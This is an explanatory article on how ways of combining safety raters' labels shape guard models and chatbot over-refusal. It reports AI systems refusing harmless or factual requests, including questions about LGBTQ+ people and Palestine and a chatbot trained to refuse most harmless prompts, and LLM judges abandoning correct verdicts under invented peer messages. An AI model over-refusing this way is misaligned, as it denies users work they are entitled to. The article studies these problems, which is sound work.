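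Developers also publish refusal rates for harmless requests in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Each developer chooses its own prompts and judge, so rates from different cards are hard to compare. Readers also can't attribute a refusal rate to any-flag labels unless the developer discloses how it combined its raters' judgements.

Kang and colleagues tested 19 guard models and concluded that they often err towards missing harms rather than raising false alarms. Ferrao and colleagues found the same on two sets of difficult prompts, where 64% and 69% of their basic model's errors were missed harms. On ToxicChat, which contains real conversations between users and chatbots, the model's errors were closer to evenly split between missed harms and false alarms. Tests full of disguised attacks can therefore make over-refusal look rarer than it is for ordinary users.

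### Where developers can undo the effect

The first opportunity is to correct the labels before training. For *Protect* (2025), a set of guard models for businesses, a larger "teacher" model reviewed the training labels and changed about 21% of them, mostly items wrongly labelled "Failed". In the example with 10,000 prompts, a review could concentrate on the 1,949 prompts with exactly one flag, which include 90% of the any-flag rule's false alarms and only 14 harmful prompts.

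Developers can also add harmless look-alike prompts to the training data, so that "kill" appears in questions about frozen computer programs as well as in threats. The labels for these prompts must not come from the same any-flag panel, because look-alikes attract more false flags than ordinary prompts do. If each rater flags 25% of them, the panel will label 76% of the additions unsafe, and training on them will worsen the over-refusal they were meant to reduce. The rewriting method in POLY-GUARD avoids this problem because each safe example gets its label from the rule it was written to follow.

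Ferrao and colleagues instead tried to improve a guard model's reasoning. They rewarded the model for describing the user's aim accurately as well as for choosing the right label, and its F1 on XSTest rose from 0.904 to 0.958.

Over-refusal also depends on how a model is trained to respond to harmful requests. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compares models trained on refusal statements, on explanations of why a request is harmful, and on both. Those trained on explanations alone refused harmless requests least often, whether the safety data had 256 examples or 2,048.

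In theory, a developer can completely undo the effect of the any-flag rule by moving the classifier's threshold after training. If half of all raters would flag a kind of prompt, a panel of five will label it "unsafe" under the any-flag rule 97% of the time. A model trained on any-flag labels with a 97% threshold should therefore block the same prompts as one trained on majority labels with a 50% threshold.

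The difficulty is that any-flag labels squeeze the scores of disputed prompts together:

| Share of raters who would flag | Score after any-flag training | Score after majority training |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 92% | 32% |
| 50% | 97% | 50% |
| 60% | 99% | 68% |

With any-flag labels, an error of a few points in the score can move a prompt across the threshold, while the same error hardly matters with majority labels. Kang and colleagues point out that there is no clear evidence that guard models' scores are accurate probabilities, and some commercial guards' scores aren't available to users.

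A classifier can also be confidently wrong about disputed items. Muhumuza and colleagues found that their hate-speech classifier had an average confidence of 0.71 in its errors at the boundary between hateful and offensive posts. They tried three repairs after labelling, but none restored its accuracy there, so they argue that the annotation design should change instead. Because the classifier was trained on majority labels, the result doesn't show whether any-flag labels are easier or harder to repair.

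The developer can also change what a flag does. Leite and colleagues considered the any-flag rule risky for systems that remove posts or punish users, but useful for a model that alerts human moderators. A false alarm then takes up some of a moderator's time, but the post stays up. The workload could still be heavy, since a model that reproduced the any-flag labels in the example above would send moderators about four harmless prompts for every harmful one.

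### Who bears the cost

Over-refusal mostly affects people whose ordinary requests resemble dangerous ones. When false flags concentrate on prompts about sensitive topics, the users who wrote those 1,900 prompts get no answers, and other users don't notice the problem.

Older filters for online comments had a version of this problem. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2018), Dixon, Li and colleagues found that a toxicity classifier gave high scores to harmless statements such as "I am a gay man", because words like "gay" appeared disproportionately often in the toxic comments it had learned from. The team reduced the bias by adding harmless text with the same words to the training data, an early use of look-alike examples.

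The way researchers collect data can create the same association. Leite and colleagues found 60% of their tweets by searching for words they expected to appear in toxic posts, including "gay". Applying any-flag labels to such data increases the risk, since one rater's discomfort is enough to get a harmless use of the word labelled toxic.

Dialect can have a similar effect. Sap, Card and colleagues, in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), found that classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English. Raters who were told a tweet's likely dialect were less likely to call it offensive, so some of the original flags probably came from unfamiliarity with the dialect. With any-flag labels from panels of five, a classifier could learn to block a harmless expression if only 13% of raters misread it, compared with half under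 majority labels. Majority voting does not help, though, if most raters are unfamiliar with the dialect.

Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026), in *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, measured how often current chatbots refuse questions about life and opinion in 16 countries of the Middle East and North Africa. They put 864 questions from two large opinion surveys to 26 models. Of the questions, 47 were benign, such as how important family is, and 29 were sensitive, on subjects such as homosexuality, domestic violence and religious tolerance. The researchers call the difference between the refusal rates on these two groups the "safety tax".

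The tax averaged 7.3 percentage points over all 26 models. Three people checked 500 responses that the automated judge had called refusals and found that 27% contained a real answer, usually after a long disclaimer. Relabelling such responses throughout the data lowered the average to 6.2 points. Before this correction, the refusal rates among the 17 models that had completed instruction tuning (the training that turns a language model into an assistant) were 23.9% on sensitive questions and 12.4% on benign ones.

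These figures measure refusals, not lost knowledge. Zahraei and colleagues argue that the models mostly have the relevant knowledge but withhold it, a pattern they call the "alignment veto". When a model refused a sensitive question, they examined the probabilities it had internally assigned to the possible answers. On a scale where 1 means a perfect match with the survey average, these withheld answers scored 0.718, and freely given answers scored 0.690. The gap is small, and it disappeared on a wider set of 222 sensitive questions. An experiment on one model is more persuasive, because weakening the internal signal associated with refusal made the model give the answer it had withheld.

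Refusals also increased during the stages of training in which developers teach a model which answers to prefer. For the open model OLMo-32B, the refusal rate on sensitive questions rose from 9.3% to 18.6% and then to 35.7%, while the accuracy of the answers it gave improved and then held steady. This fits the idea that preference training can add refusals without removing knowledge. The researchers did not examine how developers combined raters' judgements, so the figures are not evidence about any-flag labels in particular.

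Developers may intend some of these refusals. They might not want a chatbot to voice hostility to gay people while playing an Egyptian or a Moroccan, and models refused 24.1% of sensitive questions that asked them to play such a role. That reason is weaker when a user asks how an average Moroccan would answer, which is a factual question about public opinion, but models still refused 17.6% of the time.

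Models refused sensitive questions about Palestine more often than those about any other country, 35.2% of the time, even though the answers they did give about Palestine were the most accurate. Questions about LGBTQ+ people had the highest refusal rate of any topic, at 42%.

Five of the 26 models showed no extra refusals on sensitive questions, or seven after the correction. ALLaM, a model built specifically for Arabic, had the largest increase in refusals, at 37.6 points. OpenAI's GPT-5 had almost no increase and answered the sensitive questions most accurately.

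## Rules between a single flag and a majority

Training on any-flag labels can make a model refuse whole kinds of harmless requests, while majority labels miss harms that most raters overlook. To avoid both problems, a developer can raise the threshold slightly above one flag, count votes by group, weight flags by severity, choose whose votes to count, keep every rating or add a third label. Each option reduces the most easily alarmed rater's influence over the label and increases someone else's.

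### Tuning the threshold

To calculate the best number of flags to require, a developer needs to know how bad a missed harm is compared with a false alarm, and also how often raters catch harms and how often they flag harmless items. A developer who doesn't know those two rates can try every threshold on items with trusted labels and keep the one that works best.

Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, did this with 14 language models that wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students and then judged one another's feedback. The task is unrelated to safety, but the voting problem is the same, with an objection in place of a flag. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models, and labelling five of those models' feedback took about 200 hours.

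Most of the 14 judges accepted over 96% of the good feedback but rejected less than 25% of the bad. A majority vote did no better, catching only 19.2% of the bad feedback. The researchers then tried a "minority veto", which rejects a piece of feedback if at least *k* judges object. A threshold of four worked best, catching 30.9% of the bad feedback while accepting 95.5% of the good.

The reported maximum error of 2.8% for this rule is the largest error in the estimated share of a model's feedback that is good. It is a poor guide to how many individual labels are wrong. About 7.5% of all the feedback was bad. The veto let 69% of that through, or 5.2% of all items, and rejected good feedback amounting to another 4.2%. These errors nearly cancel in the estimated share, which is off by about one percentage point, although more than 9% of the labels are wrong. Nearly two thirds of the feedback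 that the veto rejected was good. Errors that cancel are fine in a benchmark that reports one percentage per model, but they don't cancel in training data, where a model learns from each label.

If a developer needs only the percentage of good items, correcting for a judge's error rates works better than counting votes. Suppose a judge accepts 96% of good items and 75% of bad ones. If a share *g* of the items is good, the judge accepts a share 0.96*g* + 0.75(1 − *g*) of all items. So if the judge accepts 93% of them, about 86% are good. Jain and colleagues estimated such rates for all 14 judges together, using human labels for five models, and reduced the maximum error to 1.2%. The method assumes that a judge is equally reliable whichever model wrote the feedback.

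Missing votes also affected the results. The judges failed to return a usable verdict 9.7% of the time. The majority rule required eight acceptances, so a missing verdict had the same effect as an objection, and the maximum error was 14.8%. It fell to 4.8% when the researchers recovered most of the missing verdicts. The veto counts only objections and was largely unaffected. When every judge votes, rejecting items with at least four objections is the same as rejecting items with fewer than eleven acceptances. But if ten judges accept an item, two object and two return nothing, the item passes under the first rule and fails under the second. Any project that lets raters skip items therefore has to decide how to count the skips.

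The threshold of four also depended on the human labels. The researchers chose it by its results on the same six models, so the error for a new model could be larger than 2.8%. A panel of different judges would need its own threshold, especially if those judges object too often.

### When every rater sees the same misleading message

Hu and Qu (2026), in *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels*, had a panel of six open-weight models judge 200 items from each of six datasets. Each model first judged an item alone, then judged it again after a message in which six invented peers all gave the wrong label. In the control condition, the six peers abstained. The majority rule flagged an item if at least four of the six models did.

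| Condition | Benign items the average model flagged | Benign items the majority flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Judging alone | 36.4% | 21.6% |
| Six silent peers | 56.5% | 43.0% |
| Six peers giving the wrong label | 87.5% | 100% |

One item was a request for the best way to gut a fish. All six models labelled it safe on its own and unsafe after the message.

A majority vote corrects mistakes that only a few raters make. Here the message pushed most of the models towards the same mistake, so the majority was wrong more often than the average model. The overlap between their errors made little difference, because models that are each wrong this often would produce a wrong majority nearly every time even if their errors were independent.

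Requiring all six models to flag an item would have removed a good part of the false alarms in Hu and Qu's results, but it would also have missed at least half of the harmful items. Hu and Qu report only majority votes, but these limits follow from their averages. Every benign item received at least four flags, and the average was 5.25, so between 25% and 62.5% of benign items must have received all six and would still have been flagged. On harmful items, where the peers said "safe", the average model missed 22.1%. The majority missed only 7.7%, so the misses must have been spread over many items, and under a unanimous rule a single miss is enough to let an item through.

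Lowering the threshold would not have helped either. The same kind of arithmetic implies that, even when the models judged alone, at least one of them flagged 51% or more of the benign items. When its peers were silent, OLMo-2-7B apparently called everything in three of the datasets unsafe. An any-flag rule would then have labelled all of those items unsafe, even without a false label from any peer.

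The message caused few extra misses because the models switched from "safe" to "unsafe" 75.3% of the time when the peers contradicted them, but from "unsafe" to "safe" only 16.8% of the time. The models differed a lot, and Qwen2.5-32B rarely changed its verdict. Follow-up prompts meant to undo the peers' influence only partly worked. The peers were lines of text in a prompt, so the experiment doesn't show how models or people would influence one another in a real discussion. It does give developers a reason to collect each rater's judgement before the rater sees anyone else's, as the AEGIS2.0 project did.

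### One majority per group

Suppose 100 raters judge an item. Eighty belong to a group in which 20% flag it, and the other 20 belong to a group in which 70% do. The first group gives 16 flags and the second gives 14, for a total of 30, so the majority rule labels the item safe. The group-majority rule labels an item unsafe if a majority of at least one defined group flags it. It labels this item unsafe because 14 of the 20 raters in the smaller group flagged it.

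This rule favours groups whose members mostly agree that something is harmful, however small the group. It gives them far more power than Moulin's proportional veto, under which a fifth of the raters could not block either of two labels. A lone rater with unusual views loses the veto they have under the any-flag rule, unless they are the only member of a group.

The rule is an any-flag rule with groups in place of raters. It has the same weakness, because each additional group adds another chance of a false alarm, particularly if the groups are small. The table assumes independent raters and five groups of equal size. In the middle column, 20% of every group would flag the item. The last column gives the chance that a group's majority flags an item to which 70% of that group objects.

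| Raters per group | Some group's majority flags, though no group differs | A group with a real objection flags |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 70% |
| 3 | 42% | 78% |
| 5 | 26% | 84% |
| 9 | 9% | 90% |
| 21 | 0.5% | 97% |

The first row shows the any-flag rule with five raters. To keep false alarms below 10%, the developer needs about nine raters in each group, or 45 raters per item. DICES has panels of that size, but most safety datasets don't.

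Ordinary data has far too few raters per answer to find a meaningful majority within a small group, as the alignment experiment by Ali and colleagues shows. Only six of their 1,095 raters were American Indian or Alaska Native, and 138 were Black. Each answer had 3.1 raters on average, so about two thirds of the answers probably had no Black rater. Where a small group was represented, its "majority" would usually have been one person.

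The label can also depend on how the developer defines the groups. If the developer merges the twenty raters above with thirty from the larger group, the merged group has 20 flags from 50 people, and the item is labelled safe. Some of DIVE's categories are this broad. Narrower categories protect more distinct views but leave fewer raters in each. A developer who tries several groupings after seeing the votes can get almost any label, so the groups should be fixed in advance.

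Another objection is that a group may not have a common view to protect. Ali and colleagues measured how much raters within each gender, political and ethnic group agreed about toxicity. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for complete agreement, was between 0.33 and 0.44 for every group they compared. When 11 of a group's 21 members flag an item, the rule counts this as the group's objection even though ten members disagreed.

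None of these studies tested the group-majority rule. The nearest evidence comes from models that Ali and colleagues trained on one group's feedback at a time. Models trained on women's ratings had toxicity scores 0.035 lower than models trained on the same number of men's ratings. The choice between keeping every rating and taking the majority had a larger effect, a difference of 0.084.

### Weighting flags by severity

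A developer can also give serious objections more weight than slight ones. Raters score each item from 0 to 10, and the developer changes scores too low to count as a flag to zero, then adds up the rest. The table applies this method to items A, B and C from the discussion of fairness, which each had five raters.

| Item | Flags | Sum of flagged scores | Label if 8 points are needed |
|---|---|---|---|
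| A | 1 | 3 | Safe |
| B | 1 | 9 | Unsafe |
| C | 3 | 12 | Unsafe |

If the scores are accurate, the weighted rule labels both A and B correctly, unlike the any-flag and majority rules. One rater's flag is enough when the harm looks severe, but several raters must flag the content when the harm looks mild.

Adding up the scores favours raters who use high numbers. The rater who gave A a 3 could have made it unsafe by giving it an 8, and would have a reason to do so after learning how the rule works. Capping each score at 7 would stop any one rater from deciding alone, but B would then pass. The developer could adjust for each rater's average score, but this penalises a rater who happened to get the worst items. The total also grows with the number of raters, so the threshold has to change with the size of the panel.

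Some evidence suggests that it is worth asking raters how harmful content is. Ali and colleagues trained models on the same toxicity ratings in three forms: the original five-point scale, a three-point version, and a yes-or-no version that left out neutral ratings. Toxicity fell by 0.242, 0.225 and 0.198 respectively. The study compared rating scales and did not test severity-weighted labels. Part of the difference between the three-point and yes-or-no results may also come from the missing neutral ratings.

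Scores from language models need particular care. After the false message about gutting a fish, one model in Hu and Qu's panel called the question unsafe but gave it a severity of 0. Weighting would have removed that flag, but three other models gave the question an 8 and the average was 5.5, so a weighted rule could easily still have labelled it unsafe.

### Choosing the jury

A developer can also decide openly whose judgement should count. Gordon, Lam and colleagues proposed a method for this, called "jury learning", in 2022. A model learns from past ratings to predict how each individual rater would judge an item. The developer then specifies a jury, for example six women and six men, and the system combines the predicted votes of raters who fit the description. According to Ali and colleagues, modelling raters individually helps recover minority views that a majority vote would lose.

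With the two groups from the earlier example, 30% of jurors would flag the item if the jury mirrored the rater pool. If each group had half of the seats, 45% would flag it, still short of a majority. The label becomes "unsafe" only when the smaller group holds more than 60% of the seats. Choosing a jury has the same effect as giving some raters extra votes. Unlike the any-flag rule, under which nobody chooses the rater who decides the label, a jury requires the developer to write down its composition, so other people can question it.

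Choosing the jury openly doesn't guarantee a good choice. A developer who dislikes a label can try another jury. A jury suited to judging racist abuse may also be wrong for medical advice, where the developer might want pharmacists rather than a demographic balance.

Another weakness is that the jurors never see the item, and a model predicts their votes instead. Predicting a particular person's judgement takes many ratings from that person, but Ali and colleagues had each person rate only five answers. With so little data, a model is likely to fall back on the ratings of others in the person's group, who often disagree a great deal with one another.

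### Keeping every rating

All the rules so far produce one label per item, but training doesn't always require one. A developer can preserve the disagreement by training on every rating. Ali and colleagues compared this with four other strategies.

Their raters, recruited through Prolific, were 563 people from the United States, 525 from Germany and seven who did not give a country. Most were White (68%), and many were young (44% were aged 18 to 30). The researchers had already excluded about a quarter of their recruits because their work was inattentive or rushed. Each person rated five answers for toxicity and four other qualities. The answers came from a model without safety training, which was sometimes told to reply as a particular kind of person, such as someone who believes in patriarchy. Raters gave different scores to about 85% of the answers, but this includes differences of a single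 point on the five-point scale.

The researchers then trained seven models of between 1 and 14 billion parameters on each version of the toxicity ratings. They used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to prefer one answer over another. GPT-4o-mini scored the toxicity of the models' answers. The label counts below follow from the published totals.

| Strategy | Toxicity labels available | Change in toxicity |
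|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | At most 1,761 | −0.158 |
| Use one rater's rating | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Keep only answers with full agreement | About 250 | −0.039 |

The amount of data could explain the last row, since a rule that discards six answers out of seven leaves little to learn from, and it could also explain part of the first strategy's lead. But averaging gives only one label per answer and still reduced toxicity 45% more than the majority vote did, probably because one strong objection shifts an average but often leaves a majority label unchanged. The comparison isn't perfect, because three raters on a five-point scale may all choose different scores, and the majority version may have lost those answers.

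With about three raters per answer and this much disagreement, the majority vote did barely better than one rater chosen at random.

The any-flag rule, which was not among the five, would have given each answer the most toxic rating that any rater chose. The results support giving weight to a dissenting rater's judgment, but not letting one rater determine the outcome.

The published results include no refusal rate, so some of the fall in toxicity could still come from refusals. A related experiment provides slight evidence against this. Training on the toxicity ratings alone also raised emotional awareness (how well an answer recognises the user's feelings) by 0.068, and curt refusals would probably have lowered it, though sympathetic ones might not have.

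Keeping every rating favours no particular rater, but it gives groups influence in proportion to their numbers, and the 748 White raters in this study supplied most of the data. It also only postpones the decision, because a chatbot still has to answer or refuse and a guard model still needs a threshold.

### A third label

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes guard models that label prompts and answers "safe", "unsafe" or "controversial". Content is controversial if its harmfulness depends on the context or on the policy in force. Whoever uses the models chooses whether to count controversial content as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode).

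Few of the 1.19 million training examples had a controversial label to begin with, so the team produced such labels in four steps:

1. Split the training data into two halves.
2. On the first half, train two models, one with extra safe examples and one with extra unsafe examples, so that one becomes stricter than the other.
3. Have both models label the second half, and mark an example as controversial if they disagree.
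4. Swap the halves and repeat.

(The report is inconsistent about which mixture makes the model stricter. In its preliminary test, extra safe examples made a model more permissive.) A larger model then helped correct errors in the labels.

Strict mode thus resembles an any-flag rule over two automated judges, and loose mode resembles a rule that requires both to flag. "Controversial" means that two models trained on different data mixtures disagreed. People may agree about such an item, or disagree strongly about one that both models labelled the same way.

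To test the third label, the team also trained a version of its 4-billion-parameter model without that label. The table gives F1 scores (1 is perfect) for prompts.

| Benchmark | Two labels | Three labels, strict | Three labels, loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Aegis | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| AEGIS2.0 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Average of all seven benchmarks | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.85 |

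Loose mode is much better on the first two benchmarks, which have permissive standards, and strict mode is better on Aegis. On average across all seven benchmarks, neither mode beats the model with two labels. The third label helps only when the right mode can be picked for each standard.

The team's main comparison with other guard models picks the better mode, strict or loose, for each benchmark after the results are in. Scored this way, the team's largest model has an average F1 of 0.90 on English prompts. With either mode alone, the average is 0.86, slightly below the 0.87 of a rival, PolyGuard. A developer can expect something like the higher figure only if they know which standard applies. The choice matters less for English answers, where the model averages 0.84 in strict mode and 0.82 in loose mode, both above the best rival's 0.80.

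A setting that works in English may also fail in other languages. On a multilingual set of prompts, the largest model's F1 falls from 0.92 in strict mode to 0.75 in loose mode for English, and from 0.84 to 0.44 for a group of 30 less common languages. Switching from strict to loose mode can only remove flags, so the drop comes from missed harms.

An experiment in the same report suggests that training a chatbot on strict labels can make it refuse too often. The team trained a small chatbot with a reward of 1 if the guard model classified its output as safe and 0 if the output was classified as unsafe or controversial. On prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, the share of safe responses rose from 65% to 100%, according to a separate classifier, while the refusal rate rose from 13% to 97%. The test set had 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 harmless ones. If the refusal rate covers all of them,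 the chatbot must have refused at least 64% of the harmless prompts. A second reward, which also penalised refusals and favoured helpful answers, gave 98% safe responses with a refusal rate of 5%.

Three labels allow only two dividing lines, and policies vary more than that. In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) had people label the same 62 pairs of images under five policies. The share labelled unsafe ranged from none under the most permissive policy to 59% under the strictest, which bans pictures of people kissing. The two extremes are deliberately odd, but no single "controversial" category could capture all the differences among the five policies. The researchers instead give the guard model the policy as text along with each image. Existing models handled this badly. One that the researchers had fine-tuned on the most permissive policy called every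 image safe under all five.

### Sending disputed items to a person

A developer can also have someone review the items labelled "controversial". The usual proposal is to label items with several flags unsafe, label those with none safe and send items with only one flag to a reviewer. The raters then determine which items get reviewed, and the reviewer decides how to label those items.

How useful an intermediate rule is depends on how visible the harms are. In the earlier example, 500 of the 10,000 prompts are harmful, and five independent raters each flag 5% of the harmless ones.

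| | Prompts with exactly one flag | Prompts with exactly two flags |
|---|---|---|
| Each rater catches 70% of harms | 1,949, of which 14 harmful | 270, of which 66 harmful |
| Each rater catches 30% of harms | 2,115, of which 180 harmful | 358, of which 154 harmful |

If raters usually notice harms, a reviewer has to read about 140 prompts with one flag to find a harmful one. Reviewing prompts with two flags would be a better use of time, since about a quarter of them are harmful. If most raters miss the harm, prompts with one flag become worth reviewing, because they include more than a third of all the harmful prompts. A developer can find out which case applies by reviewing a few hundred prompts with one flag and a few hundred with two.

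A review can also lead to a clearer policy. Oesterling and colleagues give the example of a policy that prohibits "offensive language" without mentioning quotations. Suppose one rater flags a history lesson that quotes a slur. A reviewer who finds that the policy doesn't cover quotations can have a line added, and every later item of that kind then gets a consistent label. But if the policy is clear and the rater thinks it is wrong, the reviewer has no special authority to settle the disagreement, and overruling the flag is also a choice about whose values count.

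A second opinion on a lone flag adds little if the flag influences it. In Hu and Qu's experiment, a single peer who wrongly said "unsafe" made models about 12 percentage points more likely to abandon a correct "safe" verdict. A language model that reviews lone flags may therefore confirm too many of them if it knows that each item was flagged. People might do the same, though the experiment didn't test them. Hiding the flags and mixing in some unflagged items would guard against this, but reviewers would have more to read.
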